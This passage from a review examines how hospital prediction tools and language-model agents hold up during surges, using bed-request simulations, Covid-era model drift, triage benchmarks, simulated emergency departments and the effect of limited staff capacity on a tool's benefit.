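| Conditions and rule | Stay in the department | Wait for a ward bed | Time a prepared bed is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: current practice | 407 | 248 | 0 |
| Ordinary: simple sum | 349 | 96 | 35 |
| Ordinary: newsvendor | 350 | 103 | 23 |
| Winter surge: current practice | 460 | 254 | 0 |
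| Winter surge: simple sum | 398 | 108 | 33 |
| Winter surge: newsvendor | 395 | 108 | 34 |

The early requests helped about as much in the winter surge as in ordinary conditions, although Cheng and colleagues had tuned the rules only for ordinary conditions. The three more advanced rules cut the wait for a ward bed by about 30 to 70% in ordinary conditions and by 30 to 64% in the surge, depending on the rule and its settings. The simple sum did nearly as well, so a hospital could get most of the benefit without reinforcement learning. The main drawback of the simple sum is that managers cannot adjust it if they want fewer empty beds.

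The software also has to work when wards can't take every patient. When only 70% of admitted patients could use a general bed, the three advanced rules still shortened the average stay by 4 to 14%. However, the researchers tested this limit only under ordinary conditions, not in combination with the surge.

The winter scenario may have been a milder test of the software than a real winter. Under current practice, the wait for a ward bed rose by only about five minutes, largely because of the 63 extra beds. If the averages cover all 18 simulated weeks, only six of which had a surge, they also understate the waits on the worst days. The simulation therefore barely tested the software in a hospital with no beds left, where requesting a bed earlier could only move a patient up the queue.

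The predictions also stay accurate throughout the simulated surge, which does not change the share of patients at each urgency level who need admission. A real winter brings more older patients, who are more likely to need a bed than their urgency level suggests, so the software would request too few beds. The Boston experiment found that predictions can get worse under load, and the North Carolina simulation found that acting on them can shorten stays. Nobody has yet tested the effect of acting on predictions that get worse during a surge.

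### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of Covid-19

Real emergencies do not always increase the number of patients in hospital. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) followed the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool, from November 2019 to April 2020. It scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. The 24 hospitals belonged to four health systems, and the researchers aligned each system's data to the week of its first Covid-19 case.

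| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals held 35% fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. Two weeks later the tool was producing 1,504 alerts a day. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals, while the change varied among smaller ones.

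The cancelled operations explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only from 9% to 14%. The rest came from 410 additional alerts a day, presumably because the patients who remained or arrived were sicker.

Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so these figures don't show how many of the new alerts were false. Many may have correctly identified severely ill patients, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could lead staff to do the wrong thing for a patient with a virus.

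Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient. Staff in the simulations above cannot turn the tool off. A tester could model this by setting a number of alerts per nurse at which staff stop responding, then measuring how soon each scenario reaches it. That number would have to come from observation, since Wong and colleagues counted alerts per patient, not per nurse.

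The study also shows why testers should not model every emergency as a percentage increase in arrivals. A pandemic scenario with 20% more ordinary patients would have predicted more alerts, but missed that wards were emptier and that each patient's chance of an alert doubled.

### What happened to other models during the pandemic

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that estimates which American veterans will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. The score is a primary-care tool, not a hospital one, but it covers more than five million people a year. The researchers treated the 10% of veterans with the highest scores as flagged.

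Precision fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. Nearly all of the drop occurred because the outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%, the reverse of what happened in simulated Boston. In 2016 the score flagged about 48% of the veterans who went on to have the outcome. If that share had stayed the same, the rarer outcome alone would have lowered precision to about 14.4%, so the model was about as good as before at identifying the right people.

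The timing only partly supports the link Kolla and colleagues draw between the drift and the pandemic. Most of the drop in the outcome came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. The later group's 90 days ended in March 2020, when Covid-19 had just begun to disrupt American hospitals. Recall fell from 50.2% to 48.0% between the 2019 and 2020 scores, but the uncertainty range for that change includes zero.

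A model from a hospital in Perth is a closer match to the Boston models. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained it on triage records from 2016 and 2017 to predict who would be admitted. They then ran what they call a simulation, replaying the hospital's records of real patients and outcomes from 2018 to 2023 in order, as if the model had been in use.

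The model still ranked patients well by their likelihood of admission. It gave the admitted patient a higher probability than the non-admitted patient in about 87% of pairs, slightly more often than in the training period. But its forecasts of how many beds the hospital would need got much worse, with the average daily error rising from almost nothing in the training records to 7.4 beds in the later ones. The forecasts deteriorated most sharply in early 2022, during Western Australia's first major Covid-19 wave.

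A model can rank patients accurately and still get the total wrong. The hospital saw about 206 emergency patients a day in 2022. If the model set every patient's probability three percentage points too high, their order would be unchanged, but the bed manager would get a forecast about six beds too high every day. A tester who reports only how well the tool ranks patients would miss this error.

Retraining the model every six months reduced the average error to 4.0 beds, and retraining every three months did no better. Williams and colleagues retrained on all earlier records each time, so records from after a recent change made up only a small part of the training data. Retraining is a reasonable defence against slow drift, but a mass-casualty incident would be over long before the next update.

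When conditions change quickly, a hospital may need to adjust part of the forecast by hand. *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* describes a tool that forecasts how many emergency patients will need beds in the next four or eight hours. During the pandemic, the time patients took to be admitted kept changing. The developers could correct for this because the tool predicts who will need a bed separately from when they will get one. With that correction, models trained on records from after the start of the outbreak predicted better than a six-week rolling average.

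Some tools showed no measurable decline in performance during the pandemic. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a tool that helps doctors decide when to order blood cultures, from October 2021 to September 2022. The study population included 328 Covid-19 patients, and although the model had not been trained on any patients with the disease, its accuracy stayed within the expected range all year. This result is useful because studies of drift tend to attract attention when something has gone wrong. However, the hospital had been adapting to Covid-19 for more than a year by late 2021, so the study does not show how the tool would perform in the first weeks of an unfamiliar disease.

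### Where simulations and real records agree

The simulated and real-world results match most clearly on precision. It rose in the Boston simulation when long stays became common and fell among American veterans when admissions and deaths became rarer.

The evidence on recall is more mixed, partly because the effect depends on why the outcome has become common. *Training and testing of a gradient boosted machine learning model* tested a tool for emergency patients with suspected Covid-19. The share who died or needed organ support ranged from 1.98% in an Omicron wave to 35.7% in a group from an earlier wave, although differences between the countries studied may explain some of the gap. The paper notes that recall usually falls when an outcome becomes rarer. By the same reasoning, recall should rise when the outcome becomes more common, which is the opposite of the Boston result.

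Both results can be right. In a wave of severe disease, patients have worse outcomes because they are sicker, and their vital signs usually show it, so the model flags more of them. In a crowded department, patients stay longer because of a queue, which their own details don't show. A mass-casualty incident combines severe cases with crowding. A model that predicts death might catch a larger share of the patients who die, because many are obviously badly hurt, while a length-of-stay model in the same department misses more long stays. The Boston figures should not be applied to a tool that predicts a different outcome.

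None of these studies measured a model's recall or precision during a sudden mass arrival of patients. Covid-19 waves built up over weeks, so Michigan had time to hear complaints and switch off its alerts. After a bomb or a bus crash, staff would have perhaps an hour to do the same. The studies also didn't measure whether a missed or false prediction in an emergency changed a patient's outcome.

Hospitals that have had such incidents could fill part of the gap by running a model on their records from the day, provided they give it only the information staff had at the time. A single incident would not be enough to confirm the Boston result. With 200 patients, of whom 150 stayed over four hours, recall would be uncertain by about five percentage points either way, more than the largest fall in the simulation. Reliably detecting a drop from 91% to 87% would take about 450 long-staying patients,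 even with a very large set of ordinary days for comparison, so several hospitals would have to pool their records.

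## How do language models and AI agents hold up?

A length-of-stay model makes one prediction about each patient, but a language model working as an agent may question the patient, order tests, start treatment and decide where the patient goes next. Many of those actions take up a bed, a scanner or a nurse's time that other patients need. Researchers have tested language models on written descriptions of casualties, on single simulated patients and on whole simulated departments, and each kind of test shows something different about how the models might perform in a surge.

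| Type of test | What it can show about a surge | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One written casualty at a time | Whether the model sorts injured people correctly | Waiting, and changes in a patient's condition |
| One simulated patient over time | Whether the model gathers the right information and completes the treatment | The effect of its orders on other patients |
| A whole department with shared beds and staff | Whether care gets worse as patients accumulate, and who waits because of the agent's decisions | How real staff would respond to the agent |

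### Sorting written casualties

START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, is a widely used set of rules for sorting casualties at the scene of a disaster. The rescuer goes through these steps and stops at the first one that gives a colour:

1. Casualties who can walk are green (minor).
2. If a casualty is not breathing, the rescuer opens the airway. Casualties who then start breathing are red (immediate), and those who don't are black (dead or expected to die).
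3. Casualties who take more than 30 breaths a minute are red.
4. Casualties are red if they have no pulse at the wrist, or if their skin takes more than two seconds to regain its colour after being pressed.
5. Casualties who can't follow simple commands are red, and the rest are yellow (delayed).

A man with a crushed leg is tagged yellow if he can't walk but breathes 22 times a minute, has good circulation and follows commands.

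*Syn-STARTS* (Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write casualty cases because usable records of real ones are scarce. For each case, the model produced a triage colour, a set of vital signs and a description of about 25 words. A program then checked that the vital signs gave that colour under the START triage rules, that they were medically possible and that the description matched them. The researchers kept 500 cases of each colour.

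They gave the descriptions to six other models, along with 54 cases that people had written from training materials. The table shows how often each model chose the right colour.

| Model | Hand-written cases | Synthetic cases, same mix of colours | Synthetic cases, equal numbers of each colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 92% | 92% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64% | 86% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 85% | 81% |
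| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 58% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 21% | 20% |

Newer models have since replaced all six, so the table is a poor guide to what a hospital could buy today. Its evidence about the test itself remains useful for longer.

Hagiwara and colleagues consider the synthetic cases a trustworthy substitute for hand-written ones. Three doctors could not tell the two kinds apart in 20 pairs, and the models' scores on the two sets correlate at 0.92. But that correlation depends heavily on Mistral 7B, which did badly on both sets, and is only about 0.55 for the other five models. Four models also scored 13 to 28 percentage points higher on the synthetic cases, probably because those descriptions state the signs that START uses so clearly.

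The score also depends on the mix of casualties. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did significantly worse when all four triage colours were equally common. One accuracy figure therefore can't describe incidents with mixes as different as those at Soroka and El Paso. Small test sets also add a lot of chance variation. GPT-3.5's accuracy typically varied by 13 points between sets of 12 cases, compared with 2 points between sets of 200.

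A short program that applied START to the vital signs would score 100%, because that is how the researchers checked the colours. The language models had to work from the description, without being given the START steps. Their instructions defined "immediate" as needing care within an hour and "expectant" as unlikely to survive with the care available. An unconscious casualty with a devastating head injury who is still breathing is red (immediate) under START, but a doctor could reasonably choose "expectant" under those definitions. Some of the models' answers that were marked wrong may therefore be reasonable under the instructions they were given.

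### Which way the errors go

Accuracy doesn't distinguish between under-triage, which gives a patient too low a priority, and over-triage, which gives one too high a priority. Suppose 20 of 100 casualties need immediate care. One model wrongly puts eight of those 20 in the delayed group, and another wrongly puts eight people with minor injuries there. Both are 92% accurate, but the first delays care for 40% of the people who need it most. The second makes the delayed group larger, which does less harm unless the hospital is very short of staff.

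Hagiwara and colleagues chart which triage colours each model confused, but they do not calculate rates of over- and under-triage. Evidence from ordinary emergency departments suggests that under-triage is a concern. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o put fewer patients in the most urgent category than nurses at the Boston hospital had. The nurses may have misjudged some patients, so the difference is not an exact error rate.

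In the same study, textbook cases were much easier than real ones. With a plain prompt, the language model chose the correct urgency level for 79% of cases from a triage handbook, but for only 52% of patients at a Korean hospital and 57% in Boston. A logistic regression, one of the simplest prediction models, did as well in Boston. Accuracy rose to 72% in Korea and 68% in Boston when the researchers gave the language model 40 similar past patients as examples. That method would be hard to use in a mass-casualty incident, because most hospitals have few blast or gunshot patients in their records. Newer models have since replaced these, too.

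### Working with only what rescuers know

Rescuers have no blood test results. *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark* (Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman, 2025) imitates this by removing the blood tests from hospital records and keeping details such as vital signs, the main complaint and oxygen use. It uses four conventional models, not language models, to predict which patients would need unplanned intensive care within 24 hours or die in hospital. Language models only helped to prepare the data, for example by sorting different descriptions of oxygen equipment into standard categories.

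The best of them, a random forest, was right for 85% of patients without the blood tests and 72% with them. Blood tests probably don't make prediction harder. Sebastian and colleagues suspect that the early results in this sample were unreliable, and the sample was small, with 222 visits by 64 patients. They held back 30% for testing, or about 67 visits, so the gap between 72% and 85% is roughly nine visits. Predicting that nobody would deteriorate would have been right about 73% of the time.

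The published scores also imply a high rate of under-triage. If about 18 of the 67 test patients deteriorated, the same share as in the whole sample, the random forest found only nine of them, with one false alarm. A tool can therefore be 85% accurate and still miss half of the patients who deteriorate.

The field version still makes the task too easy for the models because it includes the urgency level a hospital nurse assigned. The patients were ordinary emergency patients, so the benchmark tests the effect of missing information but not of unfamiliar injuries. Sebastian and colleagues plan to repeat the work on the full Boston collection, which would give much more reliable figures.

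### Following one patient

In a single-patient simulation, the model has to ask for the information that a written case would give it. *CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) follows simulated patients from registration to a treatment plan. The tested model plays the triage nurse and then the specialist, who questions the patient, orders tests, reads the results and makes a diagnosis. A second language model plays the patient, using cases from medical journals.

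Of nine models, GPT-5 was the best at diagnosis. It completed the whole process for 93% of patients, scored 75% for sending them to a suitable department, and had the correct diagnosis among its top three for 45%. It was also the most wasteful with tests:

| Model | Correct diagnosis in its top three | Overlap with the tests in the real case | Share of its test results it used |
|---|---|---|---|
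| GPT-5 | 45% | 3% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 25% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 5% | 12% |

The overlap is the number of tests on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. If the real doctors had ordered five tests and a model had ordered those five and 155 others, the overlap would be 5/160, or 3%. All nine models ordered too many tests. Journal cases are often unusual, so a wide search is partly justified, but GPT-5 used only 7% of its results, which suggests that many of its tests were unnecessary.

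GPT-5 would be the best of the three models for a hospital with unlimited capacity because it makes the correct diagnosis most often. But Llama might be better for patients as a whole in a hospital with one scanner and a full waiting room. We can't tell from Zhu and colleagues' test, because its patients don't compete for resources. All the models in the table also have successors, which may order tests differently.

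*Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger test called MedSP1000. Medical schools train actors to play patients consistently and grade students' handling of each case against a checklist. The researchers turned 1,638 of these cases into simulations, with 24,602 checklist items in total. For example, one item for a stroke patient is whether the clinician starts a clot-dissolving drug in time. One language model plays the patient, and another supplies examination findings and test results and moves the case forward when the original script allows it.

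GPT-5.5 did best of the seven models, completing 60.4% of the checklist, compared with 40.0% for the best model built for medicine. On a smaller set of cases, more computing time barely raised GPT-5.5's score, from 67.1% to 67.8% when it made several attempts and to 68.0% when several copies worked as a team. More computing time alone is therefore unlikely to fix incomplete treatment in a surge. The models were current when the researchers published in June 2026, but GPT-5.5 already has a successor.

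The overall score of 60.4% is hard to translate into patient safety because it counts every checklist item equally, including those on communication and professionalism. The grader is also a language model. Twelve clinicians reviewed 100 completed simulations, including the grading, and 97.7% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The grader might still favour answers from a model like itself, a problem that *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examines using 200 of the MedSP1000 cases.

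*ClinEnv* (2026) grades each decision in a simulated hospital stay by comparing it with what happened to the real patient, instead of using a language model as the grader. This makes the grading more consistent, but it treats the original doctors' decisions as correct. Records from an ordinary day would be a poor standard for judging decisions in a surge, when staff have to ration tests and beds.

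*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* compared a model with an expert emergency doctor and more than 14,000 attempts by medical students, using four emergency cases. The model stabilised patients and solved complex cases in real time, which is encouraging evidence that an agent can keep up with one acutely ill patient. But like MedSP1000 and the test by Zhu and colleagues, this test doesn't make patients compete for staff or equipment.

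### Running a department with four beds

Few studies have put a language-model agent in charge of a whole simulated emergency department. In *Asclepius*, the most detailed of those from 2026, the agent is the only doctor in a department with four beds, six nurses, one CT scanner and one laboratory analyser. Twelve patients arrive over a six-hour shift, and the most urgent get beds, staff and equipment first.

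Every action in this simulator takes time. A full history and examination takes the doctor ten minutes. Severely ill patients start to deteriorate after 30 to 60 minutes without the right treatment, and a resuscitation occupies the doctor for 20 to 30 minutes, so a delay for one patient can delay others.

The researchers tested three agents based on Codex, Gemini and Claude Code, each with minimal instructions. They then gave Claude Code better tools and a written manual. The full Asclepius system added treatment guidance, three helper agents and a manual that another agent had rewritten after studying mistakes from earlier shifts. The table gives average scores out of 5 for 120 patients.

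| Agent | Diagnosis | Critical actions | Timeliness | Where the patient went next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.74 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 4.03 |
| Gemini | 2.47 | 1.43 | 1.42 | 2.93 |
| Claude Code | 4.22 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 4.53 |
| Claude Code with tools and manual | 4.39 | 2.94 | 3.34 | 4.52 |
| Asclepius | 4.38 | 3.67 | 3.79 | 4.54 |

The agents were much better at diagnosing patients than at treating them. In one case, the agent with the manual correctly diagnosed a dangerously fast heart rhythm and gave fluids and a blood thinner, but nothing to slow the heart. The patient's heart rate rose from 135 to 153. When Asclepius treated the same patient, it added a drug to slow the heart, and the patient improved.

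The agent with the manual also gave worse care as the shift went on. In the first two hours, it discharged, admitted or transferred 16% of patients after ordering no more than one treatment. In the last two hours, it did this with 57%. With the same patients arriving in the same order, Asclepius did this with 10% and 12%, so proper treatment was still possible late in the shift. Testing one patient at a time would have missed the agent's decline.

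It is less clear that crowding caused the decline. The agent had also accumulated hours of information by then, which can make a language model less reliable at following instructions. GPT-5.5 missed nearly 40% of the MedSP1000 checklist with only one patient, so an agent can leave treatment incomplete even without crowding. The researchers could measure the effect of sharing the department by running each of the 12 patients alone and comparing the scores with those from the shared shift.

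*Asclepius* also reports that severely ill patients received less timely care than others. The gap was 1.13 points, which the full system reduced to 0.23. This is weak evidence that the sickest patients were neglected, because the researchers defined "severe" cases as the 20 that the grader rated lowest overall when the agent with the manual handled them. That agent's scores for this group were bound to be low, and some improvement in a second test would be likely by chance.

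The overall improvement is more convincing, although smaller than it looks in the table. The rewritten manual drew on six of the ten groups of patients. In the other four, Asclepius still raised the critical-actions score by 0.63 points, but the gain in timeliness was not statistically significant. Grading by four other language models showed the same pattern across all ten groups. However, the researchers ran each system only once per group, so they can't say how much its performance would vary if the same shift were repeated.

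None of these shifts was a surge, since twelve patients in six hours is two an hour. The researchers did not vary staff numbers, shift length or patient mix. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) argues that results from a simulated workflow support claims only about the episodes simulated. By that standard, *Asclepius* is evidence only about how Claude Opus 4.6, a model since superseded, performs in a small department on an ordinary day.

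### When sensible orders exhaust the scanner

The most important failures in a surge may come from decisions that are reasonable for each patient. Suppose a department has one CT scanner that can do three scans an hour. After a coach crash, 12 casualties an hour arrive for two hours, and the agent orders scans for half of them, twice as many as the scanner can do in that time. Each of these patients has perhaps a 5% chance of a hidden injury that needs surgery, so a doctor assessing any one of them would probably agree with the order.

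After two hours, the agent has ordered 12 scans and the scanner has completed six. If patients are scanned in order, the next one the agent sends will wait two hours. A test using written cases would mark all 12 orders as correct. A simulation with one patient at a time would too, because the scanner would always be free.

Giving urgent patients priority helps only if the agent separates them from less urgent ones. If it marks all 12 CT scans as urgent, they still happen in the order they were requested. A more selective agent might order ultrasound for eight of the patients first and send only the other four for CT. The scanner could then keep up, but the agent might miss an injury among the eight. To decide which agent is safer, a tester needs to measure both missed injuries and delays.

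AI agents realistically could overload a hospital during a surge by ordering too many tests. Too many CT scans caused unacceptable queues in the Swedish hospital exercises, and GPT-5 ordered far more tests than it used even without a surge. The risk could be greater if a hospital ran a separate agent for each patient, since each would order tests without any information about the others.

The simulator used for *Asclepius* has a single CT scanner with a queue, so it could show this kind of failure. But the grader scores each patient separately, and the study does not report how long patients waited for the scanner or which orders caused the delays. Luo and colleagues, who designed the simulator, proposed scoring operational measures as well as clinical ones.

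A tester could find the cause of a delay by repeating a simulated shift with one scan removed. If the other patients then waited a combined 40 minutes less, the scan had added 40 minutes to their waits. The tester would need to run each version many times.

### Would a simple rule do as well?

*Asclepius* compares its system only with other language-model agents. This comparison shows which agent is better, but a hospital also needs to know whether any of them is better than the rules it already uses. A suitable baseline would be a program that always sees the most urgent patient first and orders a standard set of tests and treatments for each complaint. It would probably diagnose unusual cases less accurately, but it would be as thorough after four hours as at the start.

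*Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (Gupta, Kumar and Dang, 2026) simulates a system for Indian public hospitals, where outpatient departments see between 200 and 8,000 patients a day. A language model estimates how severe each patient's condition is, and other components assign doctors and reorder the queue as needs change. Because these departments currently see patients in order of arrival, any reasonable sorting by urgency should help the sickest, which makes a benefit easy to show. Emergency departments already sort patients by urgency, so an agent there would have to do better than a nurse using standard triage rules.

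The bed-request study by Cheng and colleagues made a stronger comparison because it included current practice and a simple sum of probabilities. The researchers also recorded 1.2 million decisions for each method and scenario and used them to build small decision trees that imitate the methods. Staff can read these trees and check whether the rules make sense. Testers could try the same with a language-model agent, although its decisions may depend on too many details of each patient's notes to fit in a small tree.

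A first surge test of the *Asclepius* agents would need only modest changes. The researchers could send 24 patients instead of 12, or halve the number of nurses, and run the simple rule on the same shifts. They should also measure the agent's speed, because the simulator's clock stops while the agent works and a slow agent loses no simulated time. Asclepius took an average of 118 minutes to complete a six-hour shift with two arrivals an hour, and nobody has shown that it could keep up with 20 an hour.

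## Does a tool still help when there are too few staff to act on it?

Suppose a hospital tool flags 40 patients in a shift as likely to be getting worse, and 10 of them are. On a weekday, staff review all 40 and find all 10. At the weekend they have time for only 12 reviews. If they take the alerts in random order, they find 3 of the 10 on average. The predictions are equally good on both days, but the benefit is 70% smaller at the weekend.

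The usual accuracy figures are the same on both days. Suppose 12 patients in the hospital are getting worse and the tool misses two of them. Its precision is 10 of 40, or 25%, and its recall is 10 of 12, or 83%. But the share of those 12 patients whom staff reach because of the tool falls from 83% to 25%.

A staff shortage of this size is plausible. If a review takes 20 minutes, 12 reviews fill four hours of one nurse's time, and 40 take more than 13 hours. Luck also matters, because in about one weekend shift in nine, 12 reviews chosen at random would find at most one of the 10 patients.

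A surge increases the number of correct alerts that go unread, even if the tool stays just as accurate. With 60 alerts, 15 of them correct, staff who review 12 at random still find 3 patients on average, which leaves 12 correct alerts unread instead of 7.

The tool could even do harm at the weekend. If an experienced nurse would find four of the 12 deteriorating patients by walking round the wards for those four hours, working through random alerts would be a worse use of the time.

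### Ranking the alerts

Staff will usually find more patients if they start with the highest-scoring alerts. The gain depends on how well the scores separate the 10 correct alerts from the 30 false ones. The table assumes that a correct alert scores higher than a false one in 75 of 100 pairs, and that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Reviews | Found in random order | Found in ranked order | Found with a perfect ranking |
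|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 6 |
| 12 | 3 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Ranking nearly doubles the number of patients found when staff can do only 12 reviews, but makes no difference when they can do 40, because they then see everyone. With 12 reviews, staff would find about 4.5 patients if the scores ranked only 65 of 100 pairs correctly, and about 6.9 if they ranked 85 correctly.

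Testers should measure how accurately the tool ranks patients among flagged patients only. A tool's published accuracy figure normally covers all patients, including many who are obviously well and easy to score. Flagged patients are more alike, so the tool will usually rank them less accurately.

*Estimation and Evaluation of the Resource-Constrained Optimal Dynamic Treatment Rule* (2025), a paper on keeping people in HIV care, suggests plotting the average outcome against the share of people a programme has the capacity to help. A straight line shows what the programme would achieve by choosing people at random, and the gap between the curve and that line is the value of choosing well. A hospital could draw the same graph for its alerts and mark its weekday and weekend staffing levels on it.

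Risk isn't always the best basis for ranking patients. *Intervention effects based on potential benefit* (Levis, Ben-Michael and Kennedy, 2024) shows that when a service can reach only some people, it gets the best average outcome by choosing those who stand to gain most. The gain depends on how much the treatment helps and how likely the person is to miss out on it otherwise. Suppose one patient has a 60% risk of sepsis, but doctors are already treating 90% of similar patients. Another has a 30% risk, and doctors are treating half of similar patients. The chance of an untreated case is 6% for the first and 15% for the second, so the nurse should see the second patient first.

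Ranking also requires someone to see all the alerts together, which no one can do if each appears on a different doctor's screen. The hospital can raise the score needed to trigger an alert, but a level that suits weekend staffing would leave patients unflagged on weekdays, when staff have time to respond to more alerts.

### Counting only what staff can do

Net benefit is a standard way to put correct and false alerts on one scale:

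net benefit = [true positives − false positives × p / (1 − p)] / patients

Here p is the lowest risk at which staff would want to review a patient. If p is 10%, they accept nine false alarms for each correct alert, so a false alarm counts one ninth as much. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that an increase of 0.01 in net benefit is equivalent to one more correct alert per 100 people, with no more false alarms.

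The standard calculation assumes that staff act on every alert. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models in the presence of resource constraints* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) instead calculates a "realised net benefit", which allows for limited capacity. The table gives the realised net benefit of the 40 alerts, assuming the hospital has 400 patients and an unread alert does no harm.

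| Reviews | Patients found | False alarms reviewed | Net benefit per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 10 | 30 | 1.67 |
| 12 in random order | 3 | 9 | 0.50 |
| 12 in ranked order | 5.6 | 6.4 | 1.22 |

Ranking recovers most of the lost value, because staff also spend less time on false alarms. The standard calculation would give 1.67 for both the weekday and the weekend.

Singh and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical model for admitting patients to intensive care. An absolute limit, such as three free beds, reduces the benefit of the model. If the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, it regains some of the benefit, but a false alarm then does more harm because it takes a bed from a surgical patient. The best rule for using the model changes with the limit, so a rule tuned on an ordinary day may be wrong for a mass-casualty incident, even if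 the predictions remain accurate.

### How working days change the value of a prediction

The most detailed figures on staff capacity come from surgery. In *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021) replayed 19,331 surgical admissions to a Los Angeles hospital, 969 of which led to an unplanned readmission through the emergency department within 30 days. On each simulated working day, a clinician sees the eight patients with the highest predicted risk of readmission and tries to prevent it.

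The researchers compared four ways of predicting readmission risk. Two were regression models, one with blood test results and one without, and two were existing scores called LACE and HOSPITAL. The table shows how many of the patients seen were later readmitted.

| Prediction | Pairs ranked correctly, per 100 | Mondays only | Mondays and Wednesdays | Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with blood tests | 85 | 258 | 423 | 672 |
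| Regression without blood tests | 73 | 155 | 263 | 502 |
| LACE | 74 | 91 | 178 | 456 |
| HOSPITAL | 72 | 86 | 173 | 437 |

With the best model, a clinician who worked only on Mondays reached 27% of the patients who would be readmitted, compared with 69% for one who worked Monday to Friday. The Monday clinician saw about a fifth as many patients but reached 38% as many of those who would be readmitted, because the model ranked the most likely cases first.

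Accuracy mattered more when staff time was short. With the blood tests, the model found 66% more readmissions on the Monday schedule and 34% more on the five-day schedule. Mišić and colleagues explain that seeing more patients can make up for weaker predictions. A hospital that expects to be short-staffed therefore has more reason to pay for a better model, as long as it has some staff to use it.

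The timing of a prediction also mattered. LACE ranked patients slightly better than the regression without blood tests, but on the Monday schedule it found only 91 readmissions, compared with 155 for the regression. LACE works only on the day of discharge, so the clinician never saw patients who went home on any day but Monday. The regression was available from the end of surgery. With five working days, the regression's lead shrank from 70% to 10%, though patients who went home on a Saturday would still never be reviewed under LACE.

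The researchers assumed that seeing the clinician would prevent only 10% of the readmissions, or about 26 on the Monday schedule and 67 on the five-day schedule. They used the same percentage for every schedule, but a clinician hurrying through a surge might prevent a smaller share.

### When the next person in line is full

A hospital can have enough nurses to review alerts and still be unable to treat the patients those alerts identify. *Tutorial (PAD)*, a guide to Stanford's APLUS simulation software, shows how to simulate this. APLUS moves patients through a clinic's workflow and limits how many each staff member can see. The tutorial uses three models for identifying peripheral artery disease (PAD), a narrowing of the limb arteries that doctors often miss.

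The simulation covers 500 days and averages 35 patient visits a day. It compares two ways of using the predictions. In one, a central team of nurses works through the day's scores and refers patients to a specialist. In the other, an alert appears during the visit, and the doctor acts on it or ignores it at random. The tutorial cites earlier studies in which doctors overrode up to 96% of alerts.

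With the tutorial's example settings, the specialist sees at most six patients a week, two on each of three days, while about 245 patients visit the clinic. If one in four patients the nurses test needs the specialist, 24 tests a week fill all six appointments. Adding nurses would then mostly lengthen the queue for the specialist, which patients leave after waiting 30 days.

The result is a percentage of the benefit, measured in healthy years of life, that each model would bring with unlimited staff time. Medication raises the value of a year from 0.85 to 0.90 for someone with moderate disease but lowers it from 1 to 0.95 for someone without the disease, so treating one person without the disease cancels out the gain from treating one with moderate disease.

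Stanford used this method before deciding whether to adopt one of the models. In *Standing on FURM ground*, Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024) report that the most accurate model was best at every level of nurse staffing, but its benefit stopped rising once the specialists could take no more patients. When doctors ignored many alerts, the nurse-led workflow did relatively well even with few nurses. Stanford removed the staffing figures from the published report as confidential, so the direction of these results is more useful to other hospitals than their size.

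Callahan and colleagues assessed six tools, and two went ahead, including the PAD model. One of the others would have identified cancer patients at risk of an unplanned emergency visit, but the hospital would have had to hire full-time nurses to contact them, which would have cost too much for the number of patients involved. A hospital can therefore turn down a tool because it lacks the staff to act on the results.

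The PAD model went live on 15 May 2025, according to *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025). In the live workflow, unlike either simulated one, flagged patients are first asked whether they have symptoms, and the doctor is notified only if they do. This should reduce alerts but could miss patients without symptoms, who are about half of those with the disease. Tsering reports no patient outcomes, so we can't tell from the announcement whether the simulation was right. Another team plans to use the software before committing staff and money to a tool for finding a rare connective-tissue disorder (*Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*).

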